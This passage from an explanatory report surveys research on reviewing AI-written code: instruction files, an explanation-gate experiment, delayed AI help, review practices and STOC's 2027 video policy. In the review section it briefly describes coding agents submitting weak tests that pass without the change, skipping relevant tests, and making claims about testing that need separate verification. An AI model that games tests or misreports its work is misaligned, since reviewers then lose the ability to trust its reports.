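| Duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose half as much in projects with files as in those without, even though the projects with files added more code. Both increases are statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that a gap this large would appear almost one time in five even if the two groups didn't differ. The evidence for a gap in warnings is weaker still, because warnings in the projects without files were already elevated before those projects started using agents.

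Better-run projects may also be more likely both to write such files and to produce better code, since a maintainer who writes down conventions may review more strictly and test more. Across the whole sample, projects with files had a median of 174 stars and 389 pull requests, compared with 55 stars and 87 pull requests for the others. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between projects, but not differences in how they respond to agents. If a strict team sends back an agent's convoluted code and a lax one merges it, the complexity of their code will diverge whether or not either has a file. Teams with files may also have used better models. For these reasons, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present their result as a hypothesis to test.

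Another reason for caution is that only 3.8% of the agents-first projects with files, or about seven, had committed one before the month they adopted agents. Some of the others may have written files because quality was falling, which would make the files look less useful than they are. But teams whose agents work well also have more reason to write files, and that would make the files look more useful.

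Experiments avoid these problems by giving an agent the same task with and without a file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents this way on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Files written by the agents didn't help, and they raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness in three Python projects, though it could have missed an improvement of up to 10 or 15 percentage points.

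These experiments measured whether the code passed its tests, not how complex it was, so they don't contradict the field study. An instruction to keep functions short may make code easier to follow without making more tests pass. The agents followed their instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only what an agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. The shop's time-zone rule would qualify. Developers may also need to keep such rules current. In the company repositories, 73.8% of instruction files and related settings never changed after their first commit.

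### Explaining code before accepting it

Instruction files may improve what an agent writes, but they don't make anyone read it. A tool can try to make users read code by refusing to apply it until they have explained it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested this approach, called an "Explanation Gate", on 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the library they had to use.

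Participants had up to 90 minutes to build an app for choosing university courses. A randomly chosen third worked without AI, a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used the same model with the gate. Whenever people in the last group tried to apply a block of AI code, a window asked them to explain why it worked and how it handled updates to the app's data. A second model graded the answer. To pass, people had to explain cause and effect, for example that the app waits for the database to confirm a change before displaying it. Saying that a button adds a course to the list wasn't enough. After a failed answer, the model asked guiding questions and the person tried again. People encountered the gate 6.6 times on average and needed 2.4 attempts each time.

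Sankaranarayanan then turned off the AI and put a bug in each participant's app. The app no longer waited for the database, so a course could appear to be added and then vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

| | No AI | AI without gate | AI with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Average score on automated tests | 65% | 92% | 89% |
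| People who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The gate added about 16 minutes per person, or a third of the building time, and ten more people repaired the fault. That is roughly 43 minutes of extra building time for each additional repair. People who worked without AI did slightly better on the repair, but most of them had not finished the app, so they probably had less code to search.

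The size of the benefit may depend on the gate's question. It directed people's attention to how the code updated data, and the planted fault was in such an update. A question about something else might have helped much less. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the extra time spent with the code may also have helped, regardless of the explaining. The repair came immediately afterwards, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would still have understood the code a month later.

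People may not choose to use a tool with a gate that requires them to write an explanation. At first, 72% of those with the gate found it annoying or an obstacle. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students preferred the agent for its speed and ease, although they felt they understood their code less well. Developers at work could also get around a gate by asking another chatbot to write the explanation.

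Milder versions add small inconveniences. *Flowcode* (2026) describes a programming tool for learners that has no copy button and leaves blanks in the code it generates. One user said this made them read the code line by line, but such comments are evidence of satisfaction rather than comprehension. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with versions that made people do more of the thinking, for instance by having them explain ideas themselves. People who used the ordinary assistant found the first task easy but did badly on the second.

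Having AI explain code is different from explaining it oneself. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, people who asked for explanations scored well, but they had chosen to work that way, so the explanations may not be the reason. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that people understood short pieces of code no better with an AI assistant than without one. Their reaction times on a test of mental workload were 11.2% longer with AI, so reading an assistant's answers seems to take effort too, although they didn't report that the work felt any harder.

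### Trying the problem first

Another approach is to delay the AI's help until people have attempted the task themselves. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) explains that this lets people discover what is difficult about a problem before they receive support, and then use the AI's answer to revise their own.

In the city council experiment, Zhi and colleagues found that delaying access to AI tended to help people who had 30 minutes and hurt those who had ten. People in the late-access group worked without AI for two-thirds of their time, which is a long wait before a deadline. Zhi and colleagues also cite two studies in other fields that support waiting. Math students benefited most from AI explanations when they had attempted the problems first, and writers had more original ideas when they used AI only in the second half of their time.

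A tool could also discourage early requests by attaching a small penalty to each one. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more AI help when the penalty for asking was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone, perhaps partly because people who found the puzzles hard asked more often. Later skill was more closely linked to how much people reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked. Limiting requests may therefore achieve little if people copy the answers they get.

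### Changing what reviewers receive

Most suggestions for improving code review have had less testing than the explanation gate.

| Practice | How it is meant to work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | A reviewer can follow the whole change | Proposal with indirect support |
| Attached test evidence | A reviewer can see what ran and what didn't | Proposal |
| Rotating reviewers | A new person sees the agent's work before approval becomes a habit | Proposal |
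| AI reviewers | Software comments on every change | In wide use; evidence mainly on how often developers adopt its suggestions |

In the experiment with 385 developers, participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, which supports keeping changes small. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues also considered limiting the size of changes more important when AI had written the code. But splitting a large change into smaller ones can make it harder to see how the parts work together, and each part may wait separately in the review queue.

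Rahman and colleagues propose that review tools separate the agent's claims about tests from what a person has verified. A simple additional check is to run each new test on the old code. If the test passes there too, it doesn't show that the change did anything. Gloaguen and colleagues applied this rule when they built their benchmark, and it would have exposed the weak tests that came with many fixes for slow code. A list of skipped tests would have shown that the agent building the order-history filter never ran the time-zone tests.

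Rotating reviewers would make sense if individual reviewers become too used to approving an agent's work, but the evidence that this happens is disputed. Newcomers also need longer to understand the code and may miss problems that a regular reviewer would recognize. A team could test rotation by planting a few harmless faults and comparing how many new and regular reviewers find.

AI reviewers are already common, but developers adopt a much smaller share of their suggestions than of people's. Zhong and colleagues also found that adopted suggestions from AI reviewers increased the size and complexity of the code more than those from people. This isn't necessarily bad, since a check for a missing value, for example, makes code more complex but may prevent a crash.

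Adoption rates don't measure how many defects AI reviewers catch or miss. Suppose two AI reviewers each make 100 suggestions on code with 20 bugs, and developers adopt 17 suggestions from each. One reviewer may have found 17 bugs, while the other suggested better names for 17 variables and missed every bug. Researchers could tell the two apart only by planting known faults or tracing later failures back to the review. Adoption rates are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether an AI reviewer can replace a human one.

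Replacing human reviewers with AI may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. Rahman and colleagues cite interviews and simulated reviews in which Alami and colleagues found that ordinary peer review makes a team jointly accountable for its code. An AI reviewer disrupts this because it can't be accountable to the team in return.

### Sign-off and disclosure

Requiring a named person to sign off on AI work is meant to give that person a reason to check it. Everyone else also knows whom to ask when something is unclear. Reviewers worry more about having someone to ask when the code is AI-written.

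But people can sign work they haven't checked, as the Delaware brief with its invented citations showed. Sign-off probably works better if the person signing has enough time to check and can refuse without penalty, though this is an untested judgment based on cases like this one.

Some open-source projects require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Rahman and colleagues report that these policies generally allow AI help if contributors also stay involved and remain accountable. They cite research linking such policies to more disclosure and longer discussions during review. The policies may have caused the longer discussions, or the projects that adopted them may already have been worried about AI code. Disclosure also depends on contributors' honesty, and experiments with AI labels have found mixed effects on how people review.

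A detailed disclosure of AI use is more useful than a label such as "Written with AI assistance" because it shows readers what to check. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed disclosures. In the essay's opening example, Kretschmer used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, but did all of the writing. A skeptical reader would therefore start with the facts and references.

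### A conference that asks authors to explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. The program committee worries about having too many papers to discuss properly, more mediocre work, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions.

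STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Submissions to two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just risen by 50% and 66%. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, had risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. The STOC committee therefore thought that 1,200 to 1,600 papers was a reasonable forecast and that there could be many more without new rules.

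The new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires all authors to be human and holds them responsible for the contents. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. Reviewers may also use it and must explain how.

Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to be visible and don't allow an AI-generated presenter, although authors may use AI to help with the slides and organization. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they can reject a paper for a poor talk alone. If the authors don't upload a video, the committee treats the paper as withdrawn.

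In November 2026, before the video deadline, STOC listed 1,665 submissions, twice the usual number and slightly above the forecast range. The rules didn't prevent rapid growth, but nobody knows how many papers people would have submitted without them. Some authors may have withdrawn their papers later because they couldn't or didn't want to make a video.

The video is similar to the explanation gate, because authors can't finish without explaining the work. But the gate included follow-up questions, which a recorded talk lacks. An author could rehearse a script that AI wrote, and the coauthors don't have to appear. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but they would take more of the reviewers' time. If the videos average 25 minutes, watching each one once would already take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Making them optional viewing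 saves most of that time, and authors still have to prepare as if someone will watch.

STOC calls its rules experiments, but they apply equally to all authors, so it will be hard to separate the effect of the video from that of the submission limit or of better AI. Other conferences are considering changes too. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are collecting opinions in *FOCS community survey* on how FOCS, another leading theory conference, should review papers in 2027.

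### When automated checks can replace reading

All of these practices take time, and some developers would rather spend it on better tests. A reviewer reads a change once, perhaps in a hurry, but a test runs again after every later change. For example, a developer might spend 20 minutes writing a test that places an order in New Zealand on the morning of January 1 and checks that it appears under the new year. That test would catch the time-zone fault this month and again in two years, when nobody remembers the decision. People also rely on software libraries they have never read, because others have tested and used them.

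The argument works best when someone can say exactly what the code should do, as with a function that converts dates. No test can show whether a page is confusing. Someone other than the agent that wrote the code also has to think of the important cases.

The tests must also run the changed code under realistic conditions. In the benchmark by Gloaguen and colleagues, AI-written tests that the researchers had reviewed by hand ran 75% of the changed code on average, but only 2.5% in the worst case. A test can also run a faulty line and still pass. The fault in Sankaranarayanan's experiment caused trouble when the connection was slow, so a test on a fast connection could easily have passed.

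METR's review of AI-written pull requests showed that tests also miss much of what maintainers care about. Automatic checks can enforce some conventions, such as a limit on nested conditions, but it is harder to write rules for a project's design.

Passing automated tests is even weaker evidence of what people know. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the group that scored highest on these tests did worst at the repair. This matters less if people will have an agent they can trust to make the repair. The experiment deliberately took the AI away, which is a fair way to test understanding but unusual at work.

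Finally, a mistake has to do little harm and be easy to notice and undo. The shop could release the order-history filter to 1% of its customers, watch for complaints and switch it off within minutes. Doing the same with code that charges customers' cards or deletes their records would be much riskier, because some of the damage would remain after the team restored the old version.
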